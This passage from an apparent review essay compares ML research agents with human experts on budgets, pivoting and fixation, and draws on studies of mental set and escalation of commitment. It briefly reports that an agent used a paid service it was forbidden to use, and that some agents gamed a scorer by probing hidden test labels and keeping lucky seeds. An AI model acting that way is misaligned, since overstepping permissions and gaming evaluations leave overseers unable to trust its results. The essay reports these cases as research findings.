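The most useful entry is the time of the last real improvement, compared with the time the agent stopped. If the agent was still improving when it stopped with hours left, prompting it to continue is a reasonable first response. If it had made no progress for hours, Garikaparthi and colleagues' extension test suggests that more time on the same run will bring little improvement, and the remaining budget is probably better used on a fresh attempt or a different method.

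A supervisor should also log the agent's use of resources that it can access but isn't allowed to use. Two and a half hours into one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. After several hours of failed training, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context. The spending total for the agent's own budget may not include such charges.

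| Budget | What to log | Signs of underuse | Signs of overspending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Start and end of each experiment, time of the last improvement, forecast and actual length of each job | The agent stops hours early with ideas in its plan untested, or sleeps after its last edit | A job's projected finish falls after the deadline, or no time remains for final scoring |
| Tokens | Credit used per experiment, tokens spent checking on jobs, number of compactions, use of any paid service | Most of the credit is left and the agent has tried one method | The credit runs out with days on the clock, or dozens of messages concern one unchanged log |
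| GPU time | Step number of each job at regular intervals, size of each test, hours spent on each method | The GPU sits idle while untested ideas remain, or the agent rejects ideas on tiny tests with most GPU-hours left | A long job starts without a timed trial, or the GPU is busy but the step number hasn't moved |

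## Comparing agents with human experts on the same problems

A log can show that an agent spent nine hours tuning one model, but not whether an expert would have done the same. Finding out requires records of people and agents working on the same problem. Yan and colleagues built *TraceML* for this purpose. Other studies have timed people and agents on the same task or compared their best results.

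### Seven Kaggle contests

The problems in *TraceML* come from Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests. Entrants get data, build a model, submit predictions and see their score on a leaderboard. Many publish their code as notebooks, and the site keeps every saved version. Yan and colleagues reconstructed 4,465 of these version histories from 134 contests. They also ran agents on seven of the contests and compared 207 agent trajectories with 430 human ones from the same contests.

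The 207 agent trajectories come from 31 runs. Eighteen are Codex runs, and the other 189 are branches of 13 MLEvolve searches. Branches of the same search often share their early versions. The comparisons of behavior use only runs with a twelve-hour budget, which leaves ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve searches.

Each version has a score and a time, and small language models label what each edit changed. One of the human histories gives an idea of what this record contains. An entrant with Kaggle's highest rank was predicting how hard a text is to read, and a lower error is better. In four consecutive saves, this person:

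1. switched to a larger pretrained network, which cut the error from 0.535 to 0.509,
2. added random noise to the training targets, without scoring the result,
3. fixed a bug in how the code read its validation labels, and reached 0.4989, the best score of the whole history,
4. trained for longer, which made the error worse, at 0.5062.

### How often each side changed direction

Under Yan and colleagues' broad definition of a pivot, which includes changing the validation scheme, humans pivoted on 25% of their edits, Codex on 9% and MLEvolve on 58%. Codex and MLEvolve differed this much even though both scaffolds used the same model.

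To see whether pivots helped, the team scored each of the three steps after a pivot +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. Humans averaged +0.089, so improvements outnumbered setbacks by about nine in every hundred steps. MLEvolve averaged −0.008, so improvements and setbacks were about equally common. The paper gives no figure for Codex. It says in one place that Codex gains as much as a human from its rare pivots, but in another that only the human pivots help.

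The 9% for Codex is less reliable than it looks. Codex pivoted on between 1.6% and 4.8% of edits in its six longest runs. In the four shortest, which had three to eight edits each, the rates were 0%, 0%, 57% and 63%. Pooling all the edits gives 2.8%, while a plain average of the ten runs gives about 13%. When Yan and colleagues compared versions whose code was in a similar state, humans still pivoted about three times as often as Codex.

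But an agent can pivot often even when pivots are a small share of its edits. The longest Codex run made 1,017 edits, so its 2.1% amounts to about 21 pivots in twelve hours. At the human rate, the median human history of 20 versions would contain about five pivots over several weeks. Codex saves its work in much smaller steps, which lowers its rate. A supervisor comparing an agent with this benchmark should therefore count pivots per run or per GPU-hour as well as per edit.

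Codex's edits between pivots are clearer evidence of narrowing. It devoted about 20% of its activity to *ensembles*, which combine the predictions of several models, compared with 6% for humans. In 78% of these edits, it only changed how much weight each model got. Humans' next version was 6.4 percentage points more likely to improve when they added or replaced a model, and 5.8 points less likely when they only reweighted the models. MLEvolve mostly altered the model it already had, by editing layers, changing the length of training or averaging several random seeds. Both scaffolds reran unchanged code to check a result at most about a tenth as often as humans did.

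In one medical imaging contest, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect solution scores 1, Codex's baseline run never got above 0.545. Its two runs in that contest made 166 and 102 edits, and fewer than one edit in twenty was a pivot. The same model reached 0.877 with a planning prompt, so it was capable of a much better solution.

### Recovering a score without returning to an approach

Yan and colleagues count a version as a return to an earlier one if it shares at least 60% of its features with that version and the run dropped below 50% similarity in between. A run recovers from a setback if its score falls below its best and then climbs back.

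| | Higher-ranked humans | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns among eligible versions | 531 of 5,838 (9.1%) | 1 of 658 | 0 of 344 |
| Setbacks recovered | 79% | 89% | 41% |
| Recoveries that set a new best score | 96% | 56% | 100% |

If the agents had made returns at the human rate, Codex would have made about 60 and MLEvolve about 31. Codex recovered from a larger share of its setbacks than the humans did, but nearly half of those recoveries did not reach a new best score. The paper's summary that agents recover scores as well as people is true only for Codex, since MLEvolve recovered from fewer than half of its setbacks.

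An agent can recover a score with only its current code and the latest result, because it can keep adjusting the code until the score goes back up. To return to an old approach, it has to remember the approach, still have the code or be able to rebuild it, and have some reason to think the approach will do better now. In the bird-song example, the agent could run experiment 8 only because it knew that experiment 1 had used a twentieth of the data. Codex keeps no old versions, and once compaction has shortened the early history, the agent may have neither the old code nor the reason it set the approach aside.

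Yan and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to memory, and suggest giving agents a searchable record of their own earlier versions. They haven't tested this, and the agent may also not tend to revisit earlier work. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent kept a full log of its experiments and still never returned to a discarded branch, although its scaffold didn't let it start from one.

The zero for MLEvolve is partly a result of the counting method. MLEvolve's search can go back to an earlier version and start a new branch from it, but Yan and colleagues read each branch as a separate trajectory from start to finish, so they never count going back as a return.

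About two-thirds of the higher-ranked human histories contain no return to an earlier version. Of the returns that people did make, 78% ended with a better score than the version they went back to. That isn't strong evidence for returning, because scores tend to rise over a contest anyway, so a later version will often beat an earlier one. The paper doesn't give the rate at which this happens without a return.

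### Weeks against twelve hours

The largest difference between the people and the agents is time. People worked on these contests over days or weeks, while the agents had twelve hours. A person can come back to an old idea after a night's sleep or after seeing someone else succeed with it. Entrants also borrow from each other, and 21% of the paired human histories contain at least one version that nearly duplicates another notebook's code. The agents were told not to look for other people's solutions. Yan and colleagues accept that they can't match the budgets, and they treat the human record as a reference for what people do, not as the best way to work.

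That record is also incomplete because it contains only what people saved publicly. To check whether this distorts the comparison, the team repeated it using only human versions that had a score. The share of edits meant to fix problems had been 11.4 percentage points higher for humans than for Codex, and this gap fell to 8.0 points. All the main differences the team tested this way remained, though some shrank.

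Both scaffolds ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The gap between 9% and 58% shows that a scaffold can change how often the same model pivots, but a stronger model might pivot more sensibly in either scaffold. Yan and colleagues argue that agents need a better controller more than a stronger model, but they can't establish this by comparing scaffolds on only one model. They also ran Claude Code with another small model, Haiku 4.5, for an hour on one contest. Exploration made up 36% of that run, against 8% for top humans, so the habits they found in Codex may not carry over to other agents.

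### Unusual solutions, ordinary scores

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared GPT-5 with Kaggle entrants on ten contests and also tested a weaker open model, Qwen3-32B. Each run lasted up to eight hours and allowed at most ten working attempts. A language model rated each attempt from 0 to 4 for how much its method differed from everything tried earlier in the same run, and the team rated the human entrants' histories the same way.

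Human experts and agents both tried fewer new methods as they went on, but the agents narrowed their search faster and further. In Qwen's recorded reasoning, the share of classified passages that considered fundamentally different approaches fell from about 75% early in a run to about 25% by the end.

This result seems to conflict with MLEvolve's 58% pivot rate, possibly because the two teams used different scaffolds and models and measured different things. Yan and colleagues look at which part of the code an edit changed, while Bhushan and colleagues look at how new the whole method is. An agent could swap one pretrained network for a similar one at every step and score highly on the first measure but low on the second.

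The agents had plenty of unusual ideas. Bhushan and colleagues also compared each solution with the 877 to 3,747 public notebooks for its contest. On the same scale, GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42 for novelty, compared with 0.74 for gold-medal human solutions. But only 21% of GPT-5's runs scored well enough for any medal.

The team examined what agents did after 92 attempts that ranked in the top fifth for novelty but the bottom fifth for score. In 87% of these cases the agent kept refining the idea, and the median gain was zero. One run on recognizing diseases in cassava leaves found an unusual method by its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

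Kirgis and colleagues saw agents do the opposite and drop their boldest ideas after one small test. The scaffold may explain part of the difference. Bhushan and colleagues ran GPT-5 in AIDE, which always builds on the highest-scoring attempt so far. AIDE will therefore keep refining a method that is poor by human standards if it is the best in its run. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such rule and no single score, so one discouraging result was enough for them to move on.

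New methods rarely brought immediate gains for either humans or agents. Among the humans, steps that raised novelty tended to bring slightly smaller gains in score (a correlation of −0.11), while the agents showed no clear relation. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that human pivots had a small benefit, which appeared over the next few steps.

### Forty-eight hours to reproduce a paper

A fairer test would track the working hours of both people and agents. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, did this as both tried to reproduce published machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Each paper's authors helped write a detailed list of requirements, and a language model judged how many each submission met.

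The team recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. The recruits made three separate attempts at each of four papers, working part-time for up to four weeks, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. The hour count included experiments that ran overnight.

Three of the four papers have a full 48-hour record. On those, the best human attempts scored 41.4% and OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, scored 26.6%. The agent was ahead in the early hours because it wrote a lot of code quickly while the people were probably still reading. Its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. Across all 20 papers in the benchmark, increasing o1's time from 12 to 36 hours raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. Yan and colleagues note that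 agents also gained less from extra hours than people did in RE-Bench, an earlier set of timed research-engineering tasks.

The comparison favors the people because it uses the best of three human attempts but the average of three agent runs. In ResearchGym, taking the best of three runs nearly doubled an agent's score, so this difference in scoring could account for much of the gap. It can't explain why o1's score flattened so early.

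The flattening also can't be a failure to change approach in the usual sense, because the paper being reproduced supplies the method, and it can't be early quitting, because the agent's scaffold didn't allow that. Starace and colleagues think o1 was good at producing code but poor at working out how to improve it. People could spend their later hours finding which requirements were still missing.

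Agents have improved a lot since then. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) tested newer agents on the same benchmark, and they scored between 45% and 61% on one of the benchmark's papers. These scores are higher than the human average of 41.4%, but that average covers three papers. The newer study compares its agents only with other agents, so it doesn't show whether agents or people would now score higher after 48 hours.

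### Nine agents against two researchers

Agents have clearly beaten people on some research problems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such problem, training a strong model using only labels from a weaker model. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

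Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset about which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The researchers had expected several of the successful directions to fail, so people choosing what to try would probably have skipped them.

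Besides setting the problem, the people gave each agent a different direction to start from. Without these directions, the nine agents converged on a few methods, such as *self-training*, where a model learns from its own predictions, and ended with a lower score. Anthropic published this study of its own model. The human comparison was modest, since the two researchers tuned existing methods rather than trying to invent new ones.

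Some of the agents' gains may not be real progress, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions for scoring. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, and others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction and seeing how the score changed. The team then tested two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. The best idea worked on both mathematics and coding, and the second worked only on mathematics. Another high-scoring idea gave no clear improvement when the team tried it on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training system.

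### A hundred and fifty tries against four

Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared agents with a larger group of people in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The task was to train a small model to stop a specific bad behavior, such as flattering the user or making up facts. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on several tests.

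Twenty-eight human researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours writing proposals. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviors, and the team implemented and scored them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors. On average, the agents pulled ahead after 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the agents could score an idea and improve it dozens of times, while the human researchers couldn't do this at all. The scoring is also hard on first attempts, because a method gets zero unless it improves results on every test without clearly damaging the model's general abilities. On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea scored above zero.

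Comparing the best of each side also favors the agents because their best was chosen from about 150 methods, against roughly four human ideas per behavior. If the agents' methods were no better than the humans', and every method were an independent draw from the same pool, the agents would still have the best method on any one behavior about 97% of the time, and on all seven about 82% of the time. So the result is good evidence that agents can produce useful methods cheaply, but weak evidence that their ideas are better. Model use costs about $4 an hour per agent, and the team paid its researchers $150 an hour.

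Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with one and 30 without, and both groups ended up with similar scores. The agents mostly settled on one training method for each behavior, but on two behaviors they switched to a different kind of training once it began to score better.

The agents' winning methods lowered the model's score on following instructions for all ten behaviors, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The scoring hardly reflected these drops. The methods passed the check on general abilities because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

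Agents can also improve on published results in other sciences. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested four agents on twenty scientific benchmarks, each with a published method to beat. Every agent improved on the published methods on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a mean gain of 10.4%. Gains of 64% and 46% on two benchmarks account for over half of that, and its mean gain on the other eighteen is about 5%.

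### Why agents win some of these and stall on others

| Study | Agents' effort | Human effort | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 12 hours per run | Days to weeks per contest | Strong human entrants, on most contests |
| Bhushan and colleagues | 8 hours, at most 10 working attempts | Most of a contest | Medal-winning humans |
| Starace and colleagues | 36 hours, average of three runs | 48 hours, best of three attempts | Humans |
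| Wen and colleagues | 800 hours across nine agents | Two people for seven days | Agents |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 240 agent-hours and about 150 methods per behavior | About four ideas per behavior, up to eight hours each | Agents |

In every row, the side that spent more time or made more attempts did better. But o1 gained almost nothing from an extra 24 hours, and the agent in ResearchGym gained nothing from an extra 12. Those extensions continued a single run, whereas both agent wins came from many separate attempts, each with its own score.

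Making many attempts helps only if each one is quick and its score is informative. Chen and colleagues' agents could test any idea properly in half an hour, and most of Wen and colleagues' training runs took under two hours. When tests are this quick, an agent has little reason to reject an idea on a weak test, and if it does drop a good idea, another agent may pick it up the next day. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, by contrast, had to decide what would count as evidence.

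However, fast scoring isn't enough on its own. Codex and MLEvolve could check their Kaggle submissions as often as they liked, but they still narrowed their work to small edits or changed approach without gain. Compared with the agents that won, they had a weaker model, far less time, and no one to assign different copies to different approaches. They also faced much stronger competition, because the top of a Kaggle leaderboard is the best of a great many attempts.

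In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), Claude Code changed strategy without human prompting when an approach stopped producing improvements. But it was instructed to stop as soon as it beat the published result, and it did, even when the improvement was marginal. When a problem has a score that is reliable and easy to compute, a supervisor can lose more by ending the search at the first success than by letting the agent pursue a few bad ideas.

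## Human fixation and escalation of commitment as comparisons

An agent that keeps tuning a network long after it has stopped improving looks a lot like a stubborn person. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that a familiar method can keep people from seeing a better one, which they call *fixation*. Since the 1970s, management researchers have studied *escalation of commitment*, in which people put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in.

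Fixation and escalation of commitment both show up in a log as a long series of tweaks. A fixated person doesn't see the alternative, while a person who escalates sees it and sticks with the current approach anyway. An agent may behave in either way for reasons unrelated to the human ones, and then the human remedies may not work.

### Three jars of water

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic experiment on fixation in 1942. A person has three unmarked jars and plenty of water, and has to measure out an exact amount. These three problems come from DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*:

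| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal | Long method (B − A − 2C) | Short method (A − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100, correct | 18, wrong |
| Test | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20, correct | 20, correct |
| Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42, wrong | 25, correct |

To solve the practice problem, you fill jar B, then pour off enough to fill jar A once and jar C twice, which leaves 100 quarts. Luchins gave people five practice problems that all needed this method, then two test problems that could be solved either this way or in one step, and then an *extinction problem* that could be solved only in one step.

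Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report in *Inflexibility of experts* that over 80% of the participants missed the short method on the test problems. They also report that 64% failed the extinction problem, compared with only 5% of a control group that skipped the practice problems. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, a German word for attitude, and psychologists also call it a mental set.

Missing the short method on a test problem isn't much of a mistake. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) points out that a practiced person can finish the long method in seconds, so looking for a shortcut would probably take more time than it saved. The same is true of an agent whose tweaks still bring steady gains. The extinction problem is better evidence of harm because the old method fails there and people still don't find the easy one.

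The harm varies widely between experiments. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between zero and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both test problems | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
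| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

After one practice problem, most students stopped looking for the short method. But after five, the number Luchins used, every student still solved the extinction problem, on which the practiced method fails. Failures became common only after 20 or 40 practice problems. The percentages imply groups of nine to 21 people, so the figures in individual rows are rough. Still, in this experiment it took far more practice to form a habit that survived failure than one that students dropped as soon as it failed.

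### Chess players who thought they were looking elsewhere

Solving five jar problems does not make someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues tested strong chess players. They asked the players to find the shortest win in a position with two ways to win. One was a smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight attacks a king trapped by its own pieces, and it took five moves. The other was less familiar and took three.

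All the players quickly found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters found the shorter, three-move win, compared with 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the weakest group. The players who missed it then saw the same position with one piece moved, which made the smothered mate impossible, and all of them found the three-move win.

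The smothered mate reduced the strong players' success to about that of players three standard deviations weaker who saw only the second version. A player that much weaker almost never wins a game against the stronger one. Greater skill reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same team tracked the eye movements of two new groups of Candidate Masters. Again, nobody found the shorter win when the smothered mate was available, and everybody found it when it wasn't. The players with both options said they were searching for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares relevant to the solution they had already found. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) conclude in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that the first idea directs attention towards whatever supports it, without the player noticing.

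Safdar and Saadeldin's agent did something similar when it noted that it should pivot and then proposed another variant of the same block. In both cases the stated intention was sincere as far as anyone can tell, but the search continued around the original idea. A supervisor therefore learns little from asking an agent whether it has considered alternatives.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested the limits of this effect in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* by making the familiar move a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their attention gradually moved away from it. People seem to drop a familiar idea when it is clearly bad, but not when it is only second best. An agent on a plateau is usually in the second situation, because its current network still has the best score in the log.

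*Insight into the ten-penny problem*, a study of a coin-moving puzzle, suggests that repeating unsuccessful moves can also become a mental set. It cites earlier work in which people who failed to solve a different puzzle repeated their unsuccessful moves more often than those who solved it. This may be a closer match than Luchins's practice problems for an agent that proposes five losing variants in a row, though people may repeat moves more because they are already stuck.

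### Copying an example

Seeing an example can cause fixation even without practice. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave designers a problem and showed some of them a sample design with known flaws. Those who saw the sample used more of its features in their own designs than those who didn't, including flawed features and ones the instructions had ruled out. Researchers call this *design fixation*.

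Bilalić and colleagues describe a related result from memory research. People recall fewer American states if the experimenter first names some of them, because those names come to mind and interfere with recalling the rest.

A research agent almost always starts with an example, the working code in its folder. The near-identical methods in ResearchGym could reflect design fixation, but they could also result from training that favors methods that usually work. Jansson and Smith's experimental design could test this by running the agent with and without the baseline code and comparing the range of methods.

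Finding one acceptable answer can also end a search too soon. Bilalić and colleagues recommend a study of expert readers of chest X-rays, who tend to miss further abnormalities once they have found one. The Personas agent dropped two planned methods after a first weak success, which looked like early abandonment but may have had the same cause as the chess players' mistake. An idea that works a little can lead an agent to spend too long on it and to neglect the alternatives.

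### Throwing good money after bad

Escalation of commitment entered the literature through a 1976 experiment by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw, described in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025). Participants played a financial executive, and some chose which of two company divisions would get $10 million for research and development, writing their names on each page of the case materials. Others inherited the choice from a predecessor. Both groups then learned how the chosen division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Escalation was strongest among people who had made the first choice themselves and then seen it go badly.

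In 1985, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether money already spent affects decisions about what to spend next. They asked people to imagine running an airline that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. About 85% would have spent the remaining $1 million. When the airline had not yet spent anything on such a plane, only about 17% would have put $1 million into building it.

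The first group had a nearly finished plane to consider as well as a sunk cost. Barkett and colleagues list nearness to completion among the proposed explanations for escalation, along with sunk costs, personal accountability, the decision-maker's experience and personality, and the trend in the project's results. *CogBias* (2026) adds loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which can make them gamble on a failing project to avoid accepting the loss. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled the research on these causes in a 2012 meta-analysis.

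The behavior has so many possible causes that it can't identify the right one by itself, even in people. Being close to completion is also sometimes a good reason to continue, as it was for the ten-hour training job with one hour left. A log of an agent finishing an unpromising job doesn't establish escalation unless the resources needed to finish clearly outweighed the value of finishing.

### Testing language models on familiar methods

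Tests of mental set in language models have so far given weaker results than tests on people. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) used sums with a missing number. In the harder problems, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, you have to add everything on the left and subtract 3. In the easier ones, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, you can ignore the sevens and add 5 and 9. The researchers gave GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 the easier problems either alone or after six of the harder ones.

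If the models had formed a mental set, the harder problems should have made them slower or less accurate on the easy ones. Mostly the opposite happened. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o solved two of the six easy problems when they were given on their own and four when they followed the harder ones. When the models reasoned step by step, the harder problems either raised their accuracy or left it unchanged, and every model took three steps on the problems it solved, whatever the order. Haq and colleagues interpret the extra steps as a sign of mental set. A simpler explanation is that the models took them because the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

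The experiment was a weaker test than Luchins's. It had only six problems in each condition, so one answer moved a score by 17 points and the experiment could have missed a real effect. It also had no extinction problem, because adding everything up always gives the right answer.

A better parallel to human fixation comes from slightly changing a familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) altered questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and classic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. It tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, including OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B. The models sometimes used the solution to the original version and got the wrong answer. According to the paper, this happens even when a model has understood the changed condition, and it can lead the model to override an explicit instruction.

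This is the extinction problem again, except that the practice took place during training rather than in the conversation. Removing the record of the current run should remove a mental set that formed during that run, but a new copy of the model will still have one that came from training. The paper instead proposes restating the problem automatically so that the model doesn't mistake it for the familiar one.

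A research brief can also resemble a famous problem. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent relied on a few familiar papers even though its task was unusual. An agent may tend toward the standard version of a task even when its instructions describe a different one, and a long series of tweaks would then result from what the model learned before the run.

### A model with $20 million to invest

Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. In each of 2,000 trials in the first of their four studies, the model divided $20 million between the two divisions after either choosing the first investment itself or inheriting it. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that the model gave to the division that had received the first investment.

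| Who made the first investment | That division did well | That division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 14.41 | 4.65 |
| A predecessor | 14.19 | 5.18 |

In Staw's experiment, people were most likely to escalate in the top-right condition. The model gave the failing division the least money in that condition, even though, according to the prompt, its continued employment depended on sound judgment. The amount changed by at least $9 million depending on whether the results were good or bad, but by at most about $500,000 depending on responsibility.

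The model readily moved away from bad results, which looks more like the agents that drop an idea after one poor score. If research agents behaved the same way, escalation would be the wrong explanation for their plateaus. But an investment prompt differs greatly from a research run. The prompt presents all its financial figures at once, while a plateau develops slowly and produces mostly small failures.

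In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who had made the first investment. In 500 trials after bad results, it never supported his plan to reinvest in the same division. But it also rejected the sensible plan to switch divisions in 87% of trials. Its refusal to support reinvestment therefore isn't evidence that it is good at recognizing escalation, because it rejected most plans of either kind.

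The third study appears to show the opposite. After a first investment had gone badly, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do next. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when they decided as equals, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. If the same held for research, agents working as a team might persuade each other to continue a failing approach.

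There are reasons to doubt these figures. In each group, the average share of money going to the consumer division is identical to the escalation rate, at 0.462 in one and 0.992 in the other. The groups are nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper gives 0.487, and at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The paper's discussion also places this study among those showing rational behavior in one part and calls it the most concerning in another. The finding should be replicated before anyone redesigns a team of agents because of it.

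In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years, owned stock options tied to it, faced job insecurity and a divorce, and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the failing division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in 97% of trials.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of past investment. The stock options gave the character a financial reason to support the division in the future, and the model may have just played the part as written. No group received the same division results without the personal history. The 2,000 trials also produced little variety. The lower quartile equals the median, at 64.61%, and the upper quartile equals the maximum, at 83.60%, so at least half of the trials ended in one of two answers. The study shows that a prompt can get a model to back a failing division,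 but a research agent's prompt is unlikely to include personal details such as a divorce.

An earlier test separated responsibility from other pressures more cleanly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a past decision, gives the model evidence that it should have been different, and asks how strongly the model intends to change it. In one version the model had made the decision, and in the other someone else had. More reluctance to change the model's own decision would be a sign of escalation. *CogBias* summarizes the 2024 result as models recommending that failing projects continue when the prompt mentions sunk costs, even when the expected value favors stopping. But the test as described varies who made the decision, not how much money had been spent, so it may show a model defending its own answer rather than honoring a sunk cost.

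### How far the comparison goes

The agents' behavior most resembles fixation, which doesn't require a reputation to defend. Shulman trained ten rats to take a short path to food, then forced them to take a long zigzag path about fifty times. When he let them choose again, they mostly kept to the long path. A language model can likewise repeat its past choices without caring about them, though the rats' habit and the model's repetition may have nothing else in common.

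Escalation transfers less well to AI agents because its main explanations are about motives: people want to seem consistent, hate to admit a loss, or fear for their job. A model may express such motives because it learned from text by people who had them, but a normal research run gives it no career to protect. In Barkett and colleagues' first study, responsibility on its own made the model slightly less committed. This effect reversed only when the model was given a whole invented life story.

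An agent's explanations can mislead a supervisor. If an agent writes "given the effort we've already invested in this architecture, we should continue", the invested effort may be the real reason for the decision, or the sentence may be a stock phrase attached to a choice the model would have made anyway. The sentence gives the supervisor a reason to check the decision, but not enough evidence to diagnose escalation of commitment.

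Models also differ from people in this comparison because an experimenter can't make a chess player forget the smothered mate. Bilalić and colleagues found that even after the smothered mate became impossible, players who had seen it first took 78 seconds to find the shorter win, while equally skilled players who came to that position fresh took 37. A supervisor can delete a model's record of every past attempt and ask again, which gives something close to Luchins's control group, but made from the same subject.

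To test the causes, the supervisor could save the state of the run at a plateau and ask several copies of the agent for their next experiment. One group would see the full record, a second would see the same record rewritten as another researcher's work, and a third would see only the current code and score.

If the copies that think the work is their own pivot less often than those that think it is someone else's, ownership matters and escalation is a reasonable name for the problem. If the copies without any record pivot more than both other groups, the record itself is keeping the agent from pivoting. If all three groups propose another tweak, the cause is more likely to be the code, the instructions or the model's training. About 23 copies in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between pivot rates of 20% and 60%. The test uses only tokens, since nobody has to run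 the experiments the copies propose. A pivot isn't always the right choice, so the test shows what influences the agent, not which group made the better proposal.

### Breaks and new decision-makers

The jar problems offer only thin evidence for the common advice to take a break when stuck. *Einstellung: Knowledge of the Phenomenon Facilitates Problem Solving* compared groups of eight people on the critical problem after a series of set-inducing ones. One group worked straight through and another had an unexpected interruption. As the subtitle indicates, what helped was knowing about the effect. Eight people per group is too few to say how much a break or this knowledge helps, or whether the advantage would last beyond one puzzle.

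Luchins and his wife Edith, who also studied the effect, tried many ways to prevent it. The abstract of their 1950 paper, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, reports that these attempts were mostly ineffective. Shulman adds that even using real jars and water didn't help much. A later study, *Einstellung defused*, also used real jars, at a sink, and its title suggests a better result. *Mind the Trap* reports that mindfulness practice reduced rigidity on the jar problems, but this remedy has no obvious equivalent for a model.

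Time pressure and stress appear to make the effect worse. Shulman reviews several experiments from around 1950 in which people stuck to the long method more under these conditions. In one, people who had first been given an impossible task tried the long method more often on the extinction problem. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent also went back to small changes after a bold idea failed. But the human experiments produced frustration by threatening people's self-esteem, and the agent may have retreated without feeling threatened, just because a bad result was at the end of its context.

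A break gives a person time to rest and forget, but an agent that waits resumes with the same text in its context window. Any difference in its next proposal after an hour's wait comes from the model picking its words partly at random, which it would have done without waiting. The closest equivalent to a break is probably clearing the context, but that can also erase good reasons for rejecting an idea. Human studies of breaks can't show whether the benefit of clearing the context outweighs that loss.

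The natural remedy for escalation is to let someone else decide. Staw's participants escalated less when a predecessor had made the failing investment, which is why a company might bring in a new manager to review an old project. In Barkett and colleagues' study, o4-mini did the opposite. It gave the failing division more money when it played a newly hired executive than when it had made the first choice itself. The difference is small and comes from one model in an invented company.

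A new decision-maker could still help an agent for a different reason. Luchins's control group had no old method in mind, and nearly all of them solved the extinction problem. A second model that hasn't read a run's history might likewise find alternatives, even if self-justification doesn't affect either model's choices. It should then get the question and the current results, but not the history of how the first agent reached them. If both models learned from much the same text, though, they may favor the same familiar answers.

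## Why language-model agents repeat themselves or stop early

If a fresh copy of a model proposes the same tweak as the copy that has been stuck for days, the record of the run can't be the only cause of the repetition. Researchers have proposed five explanations, ranging from how models predict text to how companies train them. Most of the careful experiments concern the first, and most of those used small models on short tasks.

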